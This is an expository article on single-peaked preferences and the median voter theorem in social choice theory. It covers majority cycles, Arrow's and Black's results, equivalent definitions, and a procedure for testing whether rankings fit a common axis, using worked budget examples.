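# Single-peaked preferences and the ideal-point model of voting between a status quo and a proposal

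## What problem does the assumption of single-peaked preferences solve?

Single-peaked preferences are preferences over options that have a natural order, such as budget levels, tax rates or school-leaving ages. A voter with such preferences has one best option and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. The idea belongs to social choice theory, the part of economics and political science that studies how groups can turn their members' preferences into decisions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described how majorities can contradict one another, so that no option is safe from defeat. Duncan Black, an economist at Glasgow, published the idea of single-peaked preferences in 1948 as a way around this problem. Political scientists later used it to model legislatures and electorates that vote yes or no on a proposal.

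### Voting on two options at a time

The theory starts by assuming only that each voter ranks the options from best to worst. The ranking is complete, meaning that the voter can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that someone who likes a small budget better than a medium one, and a medium one better than a large one, also likes the small budget better than the large one. It does not measure how strongly the voter prefers one option to another, so the theory treats a voter whom option y would ruin the same as one who mildly dislikes y if their rankings are the same. Theorists call the list of all the voters' rankings a profile.

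In a pairwise majority vote, each voter casts one vote for whichever of two options he or she prefers. There is little dispute about how to choose between only two options. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never counts a vote against the option it supports, and lets a single changed vote break any tie.

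With three or more options, the natural extension is to hold a vote between every pair and look for an option that beats every other, called a Condorcet winner. An option that beats or ties every other is a weak Condorcet winner. A profile can have at most one Condorcet winner, since two would each have to beat the other.

A Condorcet winner need not be any voter's favourite. Miller gives an example with three voters and four options, in which each voter ranks a different option first and all three rank the remaining option second. That option beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner.

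### The majority cycle

Some preference profiles have no Condorcet winner, not even a weak one. Suppose a town council of three members must choose a small, medium or large budget for a new library.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | small | medium | large |
| Second choice | medium | large | small |
| Third choice | large | small | medium |

All of these rankings are reasonable. Member 3, for example, wants a proper library but would rather save the money than pay for half of one.

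When the members vote on each pair of options, small beats medium because members 1 and 3 prefer it, and medium beats large because members 1 and 2 prefer it. Yet large beats small, because members 2 and 3 prefer it. This is a majority cycle. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022), a survey of the field, opens with the same three rankings, labelling the options a, b and c.

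Miller points out that such cycles always involve at least three different majorities. In the library case, these are members 1 and 3, members 1 and 2, and members 2 and 3, and nobody belongs to all of them. Each majority is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when someone treats the three verdicts as one opinion.

This is still a practical problem, because whichever option the council picks, two of its three members would vote to replace it with one of the others. No choice is stable unless a rule stops the council from reopening the question.

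The result also depends on the order of the votes. Suppose the chair puts two budgets to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, and members vote for the budget they prefer at each step. If the first vote is small against medium, small wins and then loses to large. If it is medium against large, medium wins and then loses to small. If it is large against small, large wins and then loses to medium. Each time, the budget left out of the first vote wins. A chair who knows the three rankings can therefore get any of the three budgets passed by majority vote without breaking a rule.

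Elkind and colleagues cite empirical studies from 1970 onwards which suggest that cycles are rare in real elections. The rules of majority voting do not prevent cycles, so if they are rare, the likely reason is the preferences that voters actually have.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, showed that replacing majority voting with another method mostly fails to solve this problem. His theorem covers any method that turns every possible profile over three or more options into one collective ranking, with ties allowed. If such a method respects unanimous preferences and orders each pair of options solely by how the voters rank that pair, then one voter is a dictator whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

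Pairwise majority voting respects unanimity, treats each pair separately and has no dictator. It fails to meet all of Arrow's conditions because for some profiles, including the library council's, it produces a cycle instead of the required ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), some commentators follow the political scientist William Riker in concluding from Arrow's theorem that government by "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea, while others reply that nobody should have expected a voting method to meet all of the conditions.

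The condition that matters here is that the method must work for every possible profile of rankings. A committee needs a method that can handle the rankings its members have, and perhaps those they might plausibly come to have, but it does not obviously need one that can handle every logically possible ranking. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019) point out in *Arrow on domain conditions* that Arrow spent two chapters of his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values* examining what happens when the range of possible rankings is narrower.

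Even Arrow's theorem depends on the exact range of preferences allowed. Arrow at first required complete freedom of ranking over only one set of three options. In 1957 Julian Blau showed that this condition was too weak to support the conclusion when there were more than three options, and in his second edition, in 1963, Arrow required that all preference profiles be allowed.

### Black's committee

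Black, by contrast, traces his work to lectures by A. K. White on whether a "pure science of Politics" was possible, in the preface to *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1987), a reprint of his 1958 book. He could not find a publisher for an early version in 1947. He did not yet know that the theory had a history, and only later read Condorcet and the Oxford mathematician Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll).

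Black studied committees because he wanted to build a theory of politics. Aldrich's *Duncan Black* quotes a 1950 article in which Black argues that a theory of committee decisions would be enough to build one, using the economist's two tools: a schedule of preferences and a notion of equilibrium.

In Black's 1948 paper, a committee has a number of motions before it. Black does not ask who proposed them, which matters a good deal once one person controls the proposals. Each member ranks the motions and votes according to that ranking, and the committee votes on every pair of motions. Black wants to find "that motion which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority" (quoted in Vlek, 2009, *Duncan Black*). In present-day terms, he was asking when a committee has a Condorcet winner and which motion it is.

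Black places the motions in some order along a horizontal line, called the axis, and marks above each one how high a given member ranks it. If the marks rise to one peak and fall away on both sides of it, the member's ranking is single-peaked, and the motion under the peak is that member's ideal point, the option he or she likes best. Black proved that if every member's ranking is single-peaked on the same axis, and the number of members is odd, then a Condorcet winner exists, and it is the ideal point of the member in the middle.

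The assumption rules out the combination of rankings behind the library council's cycle. When the three budgets are ordered by size, member 1 prefers smaller budgets to larger ones and member 2 likes the middle one best. Member 3 likes both ends better than the middle, so that ranking is not single-peaked. No other order makes all three rankings single-peaked, because each budget is some member's last choice, and a single-peaked ranking never puts the middle one of three options last.

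Black thought there was reason to expect single-peaked preferences in "some important practical problems", though he did not say that all preferences have this shape. The clearest cases are choices about numerical quantities, such as the legal school-leaving age. He warned that without single peaks, a committee may well have no motion that can defeat all the others, an outcome he called "by no means exceptional".

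Others soon extended the idea from quantities to parties. *Voters' Preference* (1966), a letter to *The Spectator* by the voting theorist Robin Farquharson, used the left-right spectrum as the axis. Every candidate has a fixed position on it, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from his or her first choice in either direction. Farquharson thought it reasonable to assume that British politics fitted this pattern, so that Conservatives would generally prefer the Liberals to Labour. Arithmetic determines the order of budget options, but the order of parties rests on a conjecture about how voters see them, which could be wrong.

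### Arrow's independent discovery

Arrow found the same result at almost the same time, before he proved his impossibility theorem. He describes this in Kelly (1987), *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow*. As a doctoral student at Columbia, he had been working on firms with several owners who hold different expectations about the future. He supposed that a firm "prefers" one investment to another when the owners of a majority of shares do, and found after a couple of tries that this preference need not be transitive. He assumed that somebody had already noticed this, and regarded it as "a nuisance because it was spoiling my theory".

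About a year later, Arrow was at the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago. Over lunch the conversation turned to parties of the left and right, and he sketched how a voter might rank them. He worked out what this meant for majorities in an hour or two and proved it formally in another day or two, but put off writing it up. Within about a month, he found Black's paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, which contained exactly the same idea.

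Arrow proved the theorem the following summer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. The philosopher Olaf Helmer was bothered that game theorists were assigning preferences to the United States and the Soviet Union, which are not individuals. Arrow set out to explain how to build a group's preferences from its members'. He already knew that majority voting would lead to trouble, tried other rules, and within weeks had proved that trouble was unavoidable. His 1951 book presented the theorem and also discussed single-peakedness as one escape from it. Barberà and colleagues note that Arrow treated it there under the heading of "similarity": voters may disagree about which option is best while still agreeing on how the options are arranged along a line.

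Arrow was recalling this nearly forty years later, and his account makes relations between the two men sound easier than they were. Igersheim (2025), in *Duncan Black and group decision-making*, reconstructs a long dispute over priority from Black's papers and those of his American supporters. Arrow's book overshadowed Black's work, and Black gained recognition only after Riker and the economists Ronald Coase and Gordon Tullock took up his cause from the 1960s onwards.

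Arrow was struck most by how late the discovery came. He told Kelly that Condorcet had all the mathematics it needed and could easily have thought of it. Suzumura (2001), in *Introduction*, reports that Condorcet's first extended illustration of the cycle concerned economic policy and used three positions: that all restrictions on commerce are unjust, that only restrictions made by general laws can be just, and that restrictions made by particular orders can also be just. These run fairly naturally from the strictest view to the most permissive. If Condorcet had asked who would rank both extremes above the middle, he might have found Black's result in 1785.

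### Five voters and a budget

A small example is enough to put these ideas to work. Five voters, A to E, must choose an annual budget of anywhere between 0 and 100 million. The axis runs from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and the voters have these ideal points:

| Voter | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal point (millions) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

Each voter likes a budget less the further it moves from their ideal point in either direction. B, for instance, prefers 25 to 40, and 15 to 5. All five voters' preferences have this shape on the same axis, so the profile is single-peaked. C is the median voter, with two voters on either side. If the group votes between 30 and 45, A, B and C choose 30, which wins three to two. If it votes between 30 and 20, C, D and E choose 30, which wins by the same margin.

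Few real bodies hold every possible contest in this way. More often, somebody proposes one budget and the members vote yes or no. Depending on the rules, last year's budget may carry over if the proposal fails, or the money may stop altogether. The status quo is whatever applies if the voters reject the proposal. Despite its name, it need not be the current policy. If funding stops when a proposal fails, the status quo is 0, however much the group is spending today.

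Some of these votes are easy to predict. If the status quo is 0 and the proposal is 10, all five vote yes, because 10 is A's ideal point and is closer than 0 to everyone else's. The vote on a proposal of 45 is harder to predict. B, whose ideal point is 20, would find 45 too much and 0 too little, and the ideal point alone does not determine which B prefers.

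## What exactly does it mean for preferences to be single-peaked?

A voter's ranking is single-peaked on an axis if, of any two options on the same side of the voter's ideal point, the voter prefers the nearer one. If t is the ideal point and x ≻ y means "the voter prefers x to y", the condition is that b ≻ a whenever b lies between t and a on the axis. For now, we assume that no voter is indifferent between any two options.

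"Nearer" only means that the voter reaches b before a when moving outwards from the ideal point. The definition doesn't require measuring distances, so it works for parties on a left-right spectrum as well as for sums of money, and stretching part of the axis doesn't affect whether preferences are single-peaked. It does rule out some odd rankings, such as Elkind and colleagues' example of a politician who most prefers an income tax rate of 20%, then 70%, then 40%.

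Suppose the five voters with ideal points of 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60 million can choose only among those five budgets. B's ideal point is 20, so B must prefer 30 to 45 and 45 to 60. The budget of 10 is alone on the other side, and B can put it anywhere below first place. That leaves four possible rankings:

- 20, 10, 30, 45, 60
- 20, 30, 10, 45, 60
- 20, 30, 45, 10, 60
- 20, 30, 45, 60, 10

A's ideal point is 10, at the left end of the axis, so A has only one possible ranking, from the smallest budget to the largest. This ranking is still single-peaked, although A's preference only falls as the budget grows. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, covers such cases by defining a single-peaked curve as one whose slope changes sign at most once, from up to down.

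### Two equivalent forms

Sometimes it is easier to use a definition that doesn't mention the ideal point. A ranking has a valley if some option lies on the axis between two others that the voter likes better. Arrow's definition is essentially that a single-peaked ranking has no valleys. Another version is that, for every option c, the options the voter likes at least as much as c form an interval, meaning a stretch of the axis with no gaps.

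Elkind and colleagues prove that all these conditions are equivalent by going round in a circle:

1. *A single-peaked ranking has no valley.* Suppose it had one, with b between a and c, a ≻ b and c ≻ b. The ideal point is not b, since the voter likes other options better. If the ideal point is to the left of b, then b lies between it and c, so b ≻ c. If it is to the right, then b lies between it and a, so b ≻ a. Either way there is a contradiction.
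2. *If there is no valley, the sets are intervals.* Suppose the options at least as good as c included d and f but left out some e between them. The voter would then like both d and f better than e, which makes e a valley.
3. *If the sets are intervals, the ranking is single-peaked.* Let b lie between the ideal point t and another option a. The set of options at least as good as a contains both a and t, so it also contains b. Since there are no ties, b ≻ a.

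You can tell whether a ranking has a valley by checking only sets of three neighbouring options on the axis. Suppose b is a valley between a and c, and option d lies between a and b. If the voter prefers d to b, then b is a valley between d and c. If not, d is a valley between a and b. Either valley is narrower than the original, so repeating the step eventually gives a valley among three neighbours. With ten options, this means checking 8 sets of three instead of 120.

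The interval form implies that each budget after a voter's first choice is next to, on the axis, a budget the voter ranks higher. B's second ranking in the list above starts with 20, then adds 30, 10 and 45. A ranking that began with 20 and 45 would skip 30, so it could not be single-peaked on this axis.

### Options on opposite sides of the ideal point

The definition doesn't settle B's choice between a budget of 45 and no budget, because it compares only options on the same side of the ideal point, and these two are on opposite sides. Miller (2014) notes two consequences in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. Voters with the same ideal point can disagree about other options. And if we know only that a voter with single-peaked preferences prefers x to y, we can infer only that the voter's ideal point lies on x's side of y.

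Preferences are symmetric if only an option's distance from the ideal point matters. Miller calls these Euclidean preferences. A voter with symmetric preferences and an ideal point of 20 prefers 0 to 45, because 0 is 20 away and 45 is 25 away. With symmetry, the ideal point determines the whole ranking, and we can infer more from one choice. If a voter prefers 20 to 45, we can infer that their ideal point is below 45 if their preferences are merely single-peaked, but below 32.5, the midpoint, if they are also symmetric.

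Symmetric preferences are always single-peaked, but we need a separate reason to believe that real preferences are symmetric. If a resident thinks that underfunding will close the library but overfunding will only waste some money, their utility falls more steeply to the left of the peak than to the right. This asymmetry can affect how people vote on a proposal.

For a single voter, the asymmetry can come from how we space the options on the axis. Any single-peaked ranking becomes symmetric if we place the second choice one step from the ideal point, the third choice two steps away, and so on, keeping each option on its original side. When the options are budgets, though, the amounts of money already fix the spacing.

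When there are several voters, there may be no spacing that works for all of them. Take four options in the order w, x, y, z, and four voters with these rankings:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | x | x | y | y |
| Second choice | y | y | x | x |
| Third choice | w | z | w | z |
| Fourth choice | z | w | z | w |

All four rankings are single-peaked on that order. If the voters had symmetric preferences, each voter's choice between x and y would depend only on which side of the midpoint between x and y their ideal point lay. The same would be true of w and z. Two midpoints divide a line into at most three parts, but these voters make all four possible combinations of choices. So wherever we put the options, at least one voter's preferences are not symmetric.

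### One voter's ranking and a whole profile

Any single ranking is single-peaked on some axis, because we can arrange the options from the voter's favourite to their least favourite. Even the ranking of member 3 of the library council is single-peaked on the axis large, small, medium. Saying that one voter has single-peaked preferences therefore tells us something only if we also name the axis.

A ranking of m options is single-peaked on 2^(m−1) different axes, counting mirror images separately. We can build each axis by starting with the voter's favourite and adding the other options in order of preference, each at the left or right end of the row. Each of the m − 1 added options can go in two places, so a ranking of five options is single-peaked on 16 axes.

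A profile is single-peaked only if one axis works for every voter, which is a much stronger condition than each voter having some axis that works for them. Adding a voter can rule out axes but cannot restore any. Two voters with opposite rankings leave only one axis and its mirror image. For every k, one voter's top k options must form an interval on the axis, and so must the remaining options, because they are the other voter's top choices. This is possible only if the axis lists the options in the order of one of the two rankings.

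Voters can disagree about every pair of options and still have a single-peaked profile. But Puppe (2016) notes in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited* that the rankings that fit one axis include at most one pair of complete opposites. Suppose two members of a committee rank the options in exactly opposite orders, and two other members also have opposite rankings, but different ones from the first pair. Each pair's rankings fit only one axis, and the two axes differ, so no axis fits all four members.

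If the options have no obvious order, as with a set of building designs, we have to ask whether any axis would do.

### How many rankings fit one axis?

On a fixed axis, 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings of m options are single-peaked. We can count them by filling in the ranking from the bottom. Last place must go to one of the two options at the ends of the axis, because any other option would be a valley. Once that option is removed, the next-to-last place must go to one of the two ends of what remains. After m − 1 of these two-way choices, the remaining option takes first place.

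| Options (m) | All rankings (m!) | Single-peaked on a given axis (2^(m−1)) | Share of all rankings | Most possible with symmetric preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33% | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% | 11 |

Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, in *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, reach the same total by counting the rankings for each ideal point separately. The ideal point fixes the order of the options on each side of it, so rankings with the same ideal point can differ only in how they interleave the two sides. For five options, this gives 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 rankings, from the leftmost ideal point to the rightmost. Voters who share an ideal point therefore have the most room to differ when that point is in the middle.

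The last column of the table comes from moving a symmetric voter's ideal point along the axis from left to right. The ranking changes only when the ideal point passes the midpoint of two options. Five options have ten pairs, so there are at most ten changes and eleven rankings. For the budgets, this rules out the ranking 20, 30, 45, 60, 10, among others, because a symmetric voter who prefers 60 to 10 must have an ideal point above 35 and so would not put 20 first.

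The share of rankings that fit keeps falling quickly as options are added. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, put it at 4% for six options and 1% for seven, and call requiring every voter's ranking to fit an extremely strong condition. If five voters each picked a ranking of five options at random, the chance that all five rankings would fit a given axis would be about 1 in 24,000. Even if we chose the best axis afterwards, the chance would be at most about 1 in 400.

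With few options, however, a good fit means little. Proximity to single-peakedness is the largest share of voters whose rankings fit one common axis, and with three options it can never fall below two-thirds. Each ranking of three options fits two-thirds of the possible axes, so the average axis fits two-thirds of the voters, and the best axis must fit at least that many.

If we know the axis and know that a voter's preferences are single-peaked, we can also find the voter's full ranking with fewer questions. Elkind and colleagues describe a method that first asks which of the two options at the ends of the axis the voter prefers. The less preferred one is ranked last, and the next question compares the two ends of what remains. Ranking ten options this way takes nine questions. Without the assumption of single-peakedness, no method that compares two options at a time can guarantee a full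 ranking in fewer than 22.

### Where the single peak comes from

So far we have assumed the shape of preferences. For public spending, economists can derive it from assumptions about what a voter values and how taxes work. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) does this for a voter who cares about private consumption and a service that the community pays for.

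Let E be the community's total spending on the service. More spending buys the voter more of the service, but each extra million buys no more than the one before. A fixed tax rule determines the voter's tax at each level of E, and T(E) is what the voter has left for private consumption. Romer and Rosenthal assume that T never rises as E rises and that it is weakly concave, meaning that each extra million of spending costs the voter at least as much as the one before. If every million adds the same amount to the voter's tax bill, the rule meets this condition.

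They also assume that more of either good never makes the voter worse off, and that utility is strictly quasi-concave. Strict quasi-concavity means that the voter strictly prefers a mixture of any two different bundles of private consumption and public service to the worse of the two. Such a voter likes balance, so one with plenty of private goods and a very bad school will give up a lot of private goods to improve the school, but less and less as the school gets better.

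Let V(E) be the voter's utility when spending is E and the tax rule sets private consumption at T(E). Romer and Rosenthal state in their first lemma that V is strictly increasing up to one ideal level of spending and strictly decreasing beyond it. They call this a straightforward consequence of the assumptions and omit the proof, which is short.

For any three levels of spending E₁ < E₂ < E₃, some mixture of the voter's bundles at E₁ and E₃ has public spending E₂. Strict quasi-concavity implies that the voter prefers this mixture to the worse of the two bundles. The actual bundle at E₂ has the same public spending as the mixture and, because T is concave, at least as much private consumption. So V(E₂) is greater than the smaller of V(E₁) and V(E₃), which means the curve has no valley and, because the inequality is strict, no flat stretches.

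In a numerical example, each million of spending costs B half a percent of income in tax. B's utility is the share of income left after tax, raised to the ninth power, times the budget in millions. The exponent means private consumption matters much more to B than the public service does.

| Budget (millions) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's utility | 0 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

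The curve peaks at 20 but is not symmetric, since B prefers 30 to 10 although both are 10 away from the peak. B also prefers 45 to 0, whereas a symmetric voter with the same ideal point would choose 0, the closer option. The usual economic assumptions support a single peak but give no reason to expect symmetry.

The result also depends on the tax rule. Suppose the state offers to pay for all spending between 40 and 60 million. Local taxes then stop rising at 40, so T is no longer concave. B's utility falls from 7.7 at a budget of 20 to 5.4 at 40, then climbs to 8.1 at 60. The grant has made B's preferences over budgets no longer single-peaked, even though B's tastes have not changed.

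Romer and Rosenthal also point out that if voters reject a proposal, the law may require the status quo to be financed under a different tax rule than the proposal would have been. V(E) then describes how a voter ranks the possible proposals, but the status quo is not on the curve, so the voter has to compare it with them separately.

### Ties and flat tops

Real voters are sometimes indifferent between options, and there are several ways to extend the definition to them. According to Elkind and colleagues, Black's original definition permits a tie between one option on the left of the ideal point and one on the right, but not a tie for first place or between two options on the same side. On a continuous axis, voters with symmetric preferences always have ties of the permitted kind. For example, a voter with an ideal point of 20 is indifferent between 10 and 30.

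Another version, called single-plateaued preferences, lets the curve have a flat top. A voter might be equally happy with any budget from 25 to 35 and like budgets less the further they fall outside that range. The best options must form an interval, and in the strict version no two options on the same side of that interval are tied.

The loosest version accepts a ranking with ties if there is some way of breaking them that makes it single-peaked. This is the same as keeping the interval condition and dropping the requirement that there be no ties. It sounds harmless, but it lets majority cycles back in. Elkind and colleagues reproduce an example by Peter Fishburn with five voters, given here with budgets as the options:

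| | Voter 1 | Voters 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | medium | large | small |
| Next | small | medium | medium and large, tied |
| Last | large | small | |

Medium beats small and small beats large, each by three votes to two. But large beats medium by two votes to one, because voters 4 and 5 are indifferent between them and abstain. Black's definition excludes this indifference, because both options lie on the same side of these voters' ideal point, which is at the left end. If both voters preferred medium to large, the profile would be single-peaked and the cycle would disappear.

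### Testing whether rankings fit any axis

When the axis is unknown, we could try every order of the options, but ten options have more than 1.8 million orders, even counting mirror images as one. Escoffier and colleagues give a much faster procedure, and Elkind and colleagues present a version of it for rankings without ties. It relies on the fact that an option some voter ranks last must be at one end of the axis, because anywhere else it would have options on both sides that the voter prefers.

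The procedure fills the axis from the outside inwards:

1. List every option that at least one voter ranks last. If there are three or more, stop, because an axis has only two ends.
2. If there are two, put them at opposite ends. If there is only one, put it at either end.
3. Set those options aside and look at how the voters rank the rest. Again list the options that come last for someone, and place them in the next free positions, moving inwards.
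4. From the moment both ends have an option, check each new option against the innermost options already placed on the left and right. Call these l and r. Suppose a voter prefers r to the new option x and x to l, and x is not that voter's favourite among the options still to be placed. Then x must go next to l. If it went next to r, it would lie between r and the voter's favourite, both of which the voter prefers to x. The same rule holds with left and right exchanged.
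5. Stop if one option would have to go on both sides, or if two options would need the same place. Otherwise, continue until every option has a position.

Elkind and colleagues run the procedure on three voters and five options:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | e | e | d |
| Second choice | d | d | e |
| Third choice | b | c | c |
| Fourth choice | c | b | a |
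| Fifth choice | a | a | b |

Voters 1 and 2 rank a last, and voter 3 ranks b last, so a goes at the left end and b at the right. All three voters like c least of the remaining options, c, d and e. Voter 1 prefers b to c and c to a, so c must go next to a. If c were next to b, it would lie between e and b, and voter 1 prefers both of those to c. The other two voters prefer c to both a and b, so they do not restrict where it goes. The axis now begins a, c and ends with b.

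Only d and e remain to be placed. All three voters rank them above everything else, so both a, c, d, e, b and a, c, e, d, b are valid axes. With their mirror images, that makes four valid axes. We can't tell from these votes which of d and e is further to the left. More generally, whenever every voter ranks the same group of options above all the others, we can reverse the order of that group on a valid axis and get another valid axis.

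Here is a profile, also from Elkind and colleagues, that fails at once:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | c | c |
| Second choice | b | a | b |
| Third choice | c | b | a |

Voter 1 ranks c last, voter 2 ranks b last and voter 3 ranks a last. All three options would therefore need to be at an end, but one of them has to go in the middle. The library council's profile fails for the same reason. But in this three-voter profile, c is the first choice of two voters and beats both other options, so a profile can fail the test and still have a Condorcet winner.

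A profile can also pass the first step and fail later. Suppose one voter ranks four options a, b, c, d and another ranks them d, b, c, a. Only d and a are ranked last, so they go at the ends of the axis. The first voter prefers both a and b to c, so c can't lie between them and must go next to d. The second voter prefers both d and b to c, so c must go next to a, which means no axis fits both voters.

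Any three options in this small profile have an axis that fits both voters, because two voters cannot put three different options last, yet no single axis fits the whole profile. Feld and Grofman state in a note that one axis must fit the whole profile if every set of three options has an axis that fits. As Puppe points out, researchers have known that this claim is false since a 1964 paper by Ken-ichi Inada. In 2011, Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer showed that the claim becomes true if we also exclude one pattern over four options, the kind of clash that these two voters have over c.

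Therefore, whenever preferences fail to be single-peaked, either there are three options that each come last of the three for some voter, or there are two voters who clash over four options. Either kind of failure can be confirmed by looking at no more than three voters, however large the electorate is.

The number of steps in the procedure grows only in proportion to the number of voters times the number of options. Escoffier and colleagues suggest using it to find a hidden axis from a sample of votes, or to check whether it is reasonable to assume single peaks. One voter with an unusual ranking can make the whole profile fail the test, which is a problem in large electorates.

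## When does single-peakedness guarantee a majority winner?

If one axis fits every voter and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's ideal point beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. This is the median voter theorem, which Black proved in 1948. The proof is short:

1. Line up the n voters by ideal point, from left to right. Voters who share an ideal point can stand in any order. Since n is odd, one voter is in the middle. Call that voter's ideal point c.
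2. Take any option a to the left of c. The median voter and everyone further right in the line have ideal points at c or to the right of it.
3. For each of these voters, c either is the ideal point or lies between the ideal point and a. Single-peakedness then implies that they prefer c to a.
4. There are (n + 1)/2 of these voters, which is more than half, so c beats a.
5. If a is to the right of c, the same argument works for the median voter and everyone further left.

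Among the five voters with ideal points of 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60 million, we have already seen 30 beat both 20 and 45 by three votes to two. The proof shows that 30 beats every other budget too, because C, D and E prefer it to every smaller one, and A, B and C prefer it to every larger one. Those three votes are a majority however the other two vote. For example, B might prefer either 30 or 0, but 30 wins with the votes of C, D and E.

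The order of the ideal points alone determines which one is the majority winner. If E's ideal point rises from 60 to 100, the average rises from 33 to 41 but the median stays at 30. Congleton (2002) infers in *The Median Voter Model* that policies that follow the median should be more stable over time than policies that follow average opinion.

### What the proof needs

Step 3 needs a single axis for everyone. If each voter had a single peak but on a different axis, c might not lie between a and the ideal points of the voters on its other side. (Single-peakedness is enough for a majority winner, but some profiles that fit no axis have one too.)

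The guarantee also requires every voter to vote for the option he or she prefers in each pair, which rules out tactical voting and staying at home. If A and B don't turn out for the vote between 30 and 45, then 45 wins by two votes to one.

Votes must also count equally. Suppose the five voters are shareholders and E has three votes while the others have one each. There are now seven votes, and the fourth in line belongs to D, so the winner is 45. The proof still works if we line up votes instead of voters.

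Finally, a simple majority must be enough to win. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, generalises May's theorem on choosing between two options. If a rule treats voters alike and options alike, and extra support never hurts an option, an option wins by reaching some fixed quota of more than half the votes. Black's result assumes the lowest such quota. If a change of budget needs four votes out of five, 30 can't replace 20 or 45, since it gets only three votes against either. No proposal can then defeat a budget from 20 to 45 once it is in place.

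### Even numbers of voters

Suppose E leaves, so that the ideal points are 10, 20, 30 and 45. There are now two middle voters, B and C. A budget of 25 lies between their ideal points. C and D prefer it to anything smaller, and A and B prefer it to anything larger. It always gets at least two of the four votes, so it can't lose.

The same is true of every budget from 20 to 30, so all of them are weak Condorcet winners. They tie with one another, because A and B vote for the smaller of any two and C and D vote for the larger. Any budget below 20 loses to 20, which B, C and D prefer, and any budget above 30 loses to 30, which A, B and C prefer.

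Elkind and colleagues state that, in general, the weak Condorcet winners are the options between the two middle voters' ideal points, inclusive. Some of these, such as 25, may be nobody's favourite. If the two middle voters share an ideal point, it beats every other option. A casting vote also produces a single winner. For example, if C breaks ties, 30 beats every other budget.

### The rest of the majority's ranking

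So far we know only which option comes first. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) notes that a profile can have a Condorcet winner even though its majority preferences are not transitive. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (Calver, Pallan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 145 voters and five candidates. Candidate B beats all the others, but C beats D, D beats E and E beats C. If B withdrew, there would be no Condorcet winner.

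The majority's preferences can't form a cycle when voters' preferences are single-peaked, the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between two options. Every pair of options then has a winner, so the majority's preferences are transitive unless three options form a cycle. Elkind and colleagues show that single-peaked preferences rule out such a cycle.

Suppose majority preference cycles among three options, a, b and c, with b between a and c on the axis. Then b must lose to either a or c. Suppose it loses to a, so that b beats c and c beats a. More than half the voters prefer a to b, and more than half prefer c to a, so at least one voter belongs to both majorities. That voter prefers c to a and a to b, and so ranks b below the options on both sides of it, which single-peakedness rules out. If b loses to c instead, the same argument works with a and c exchanged.

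Calver and colleagues build the majority's ranking from the top, starting with the Condorcet winner. If we remove that winner, the voters' rankings of the remaining options are still single-peaked, so there is a new median winner, which comes second, and so on. In their example, 211 voters choose among candidates A, B, C and D, who stand in that order on the axis. A has 50 first choices, B has 51, C has 90 and D has 20. The median voter is the 106th in line and ranks C first. Without C, the median candidate is B, and without B as well, it is A. The majority's ranking is therefore C, B, A, D.

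Black's committee votes on every pair of motions, so five budgets require ten votes. Vlek notes that transitivity makes this unnecessary. The committee can vote between two budgets, put the winner against a third, and continue this way, finishing after four votes. The order doesn't affect the result, because the Condorcet winner beats every other budget. The chair of the library council could get any of the three budgets passed by choosing the order of votes, but a chair can't do this when preferences are single-peaked and every budget is put to a vote.

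The majority's ranking is also single-peaked on the same axis, with its peak at the median voter's ideal point c. To see why, suppose a and b are both to the right of c, with b nearer. Voters with ideal points at or to the left of c are a majority, and they all prefer b because it lies between their ideal points and a. The same argument applies to options to the left of c. So among the five voters, 40 beats 50 and 25 beats 15, whatever else is true of their preferences.

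Whether 20 beats 45 depends on the voters' full rankings, because the two lie on opposite sides of 30.

### The group is not the median voter

The majority's ranking can differ from the median voter's, as shown by an example from Elkind and colleagues, given here with budgets in place of letters.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
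| Second choice | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Third choice | 30 | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Fourth choice | 45 | 10 | 45 | 45 |

All three rankings are single-peaked on the axis from 10 to 45. Voter 2 is the median voter, and the group's first choice is voter 2's ideal point. But voter 2 prefers 45 to 10, while voters 1 and 3 prefer 10 to 45. No voter has the same ranking as the majority.

Congleton distinguishes two forms of the theorem. In the strong form, the median voter gets his or her favourite policy. In the weak form, the median voter always votes for the policy that wins. Congleton illustrates the weak form with three people choosing where to have lunch, each of whom prefers the restaurant whose price is closer to his or her ideal. The weak form needs this assumption of symmetric preferences. Without it, the median voter can vote for the losing policy, as happens in the table when only 10 and 45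 are on offer.

If preferences are symmetric, all voters whose ideal points are on the same side of the midpoint between two options vote the same way, so the median voter is always in the majority. Symmetry therefore matters little when the median option is on the ballot, but it matters a good deal when the two options are on either side of the median.

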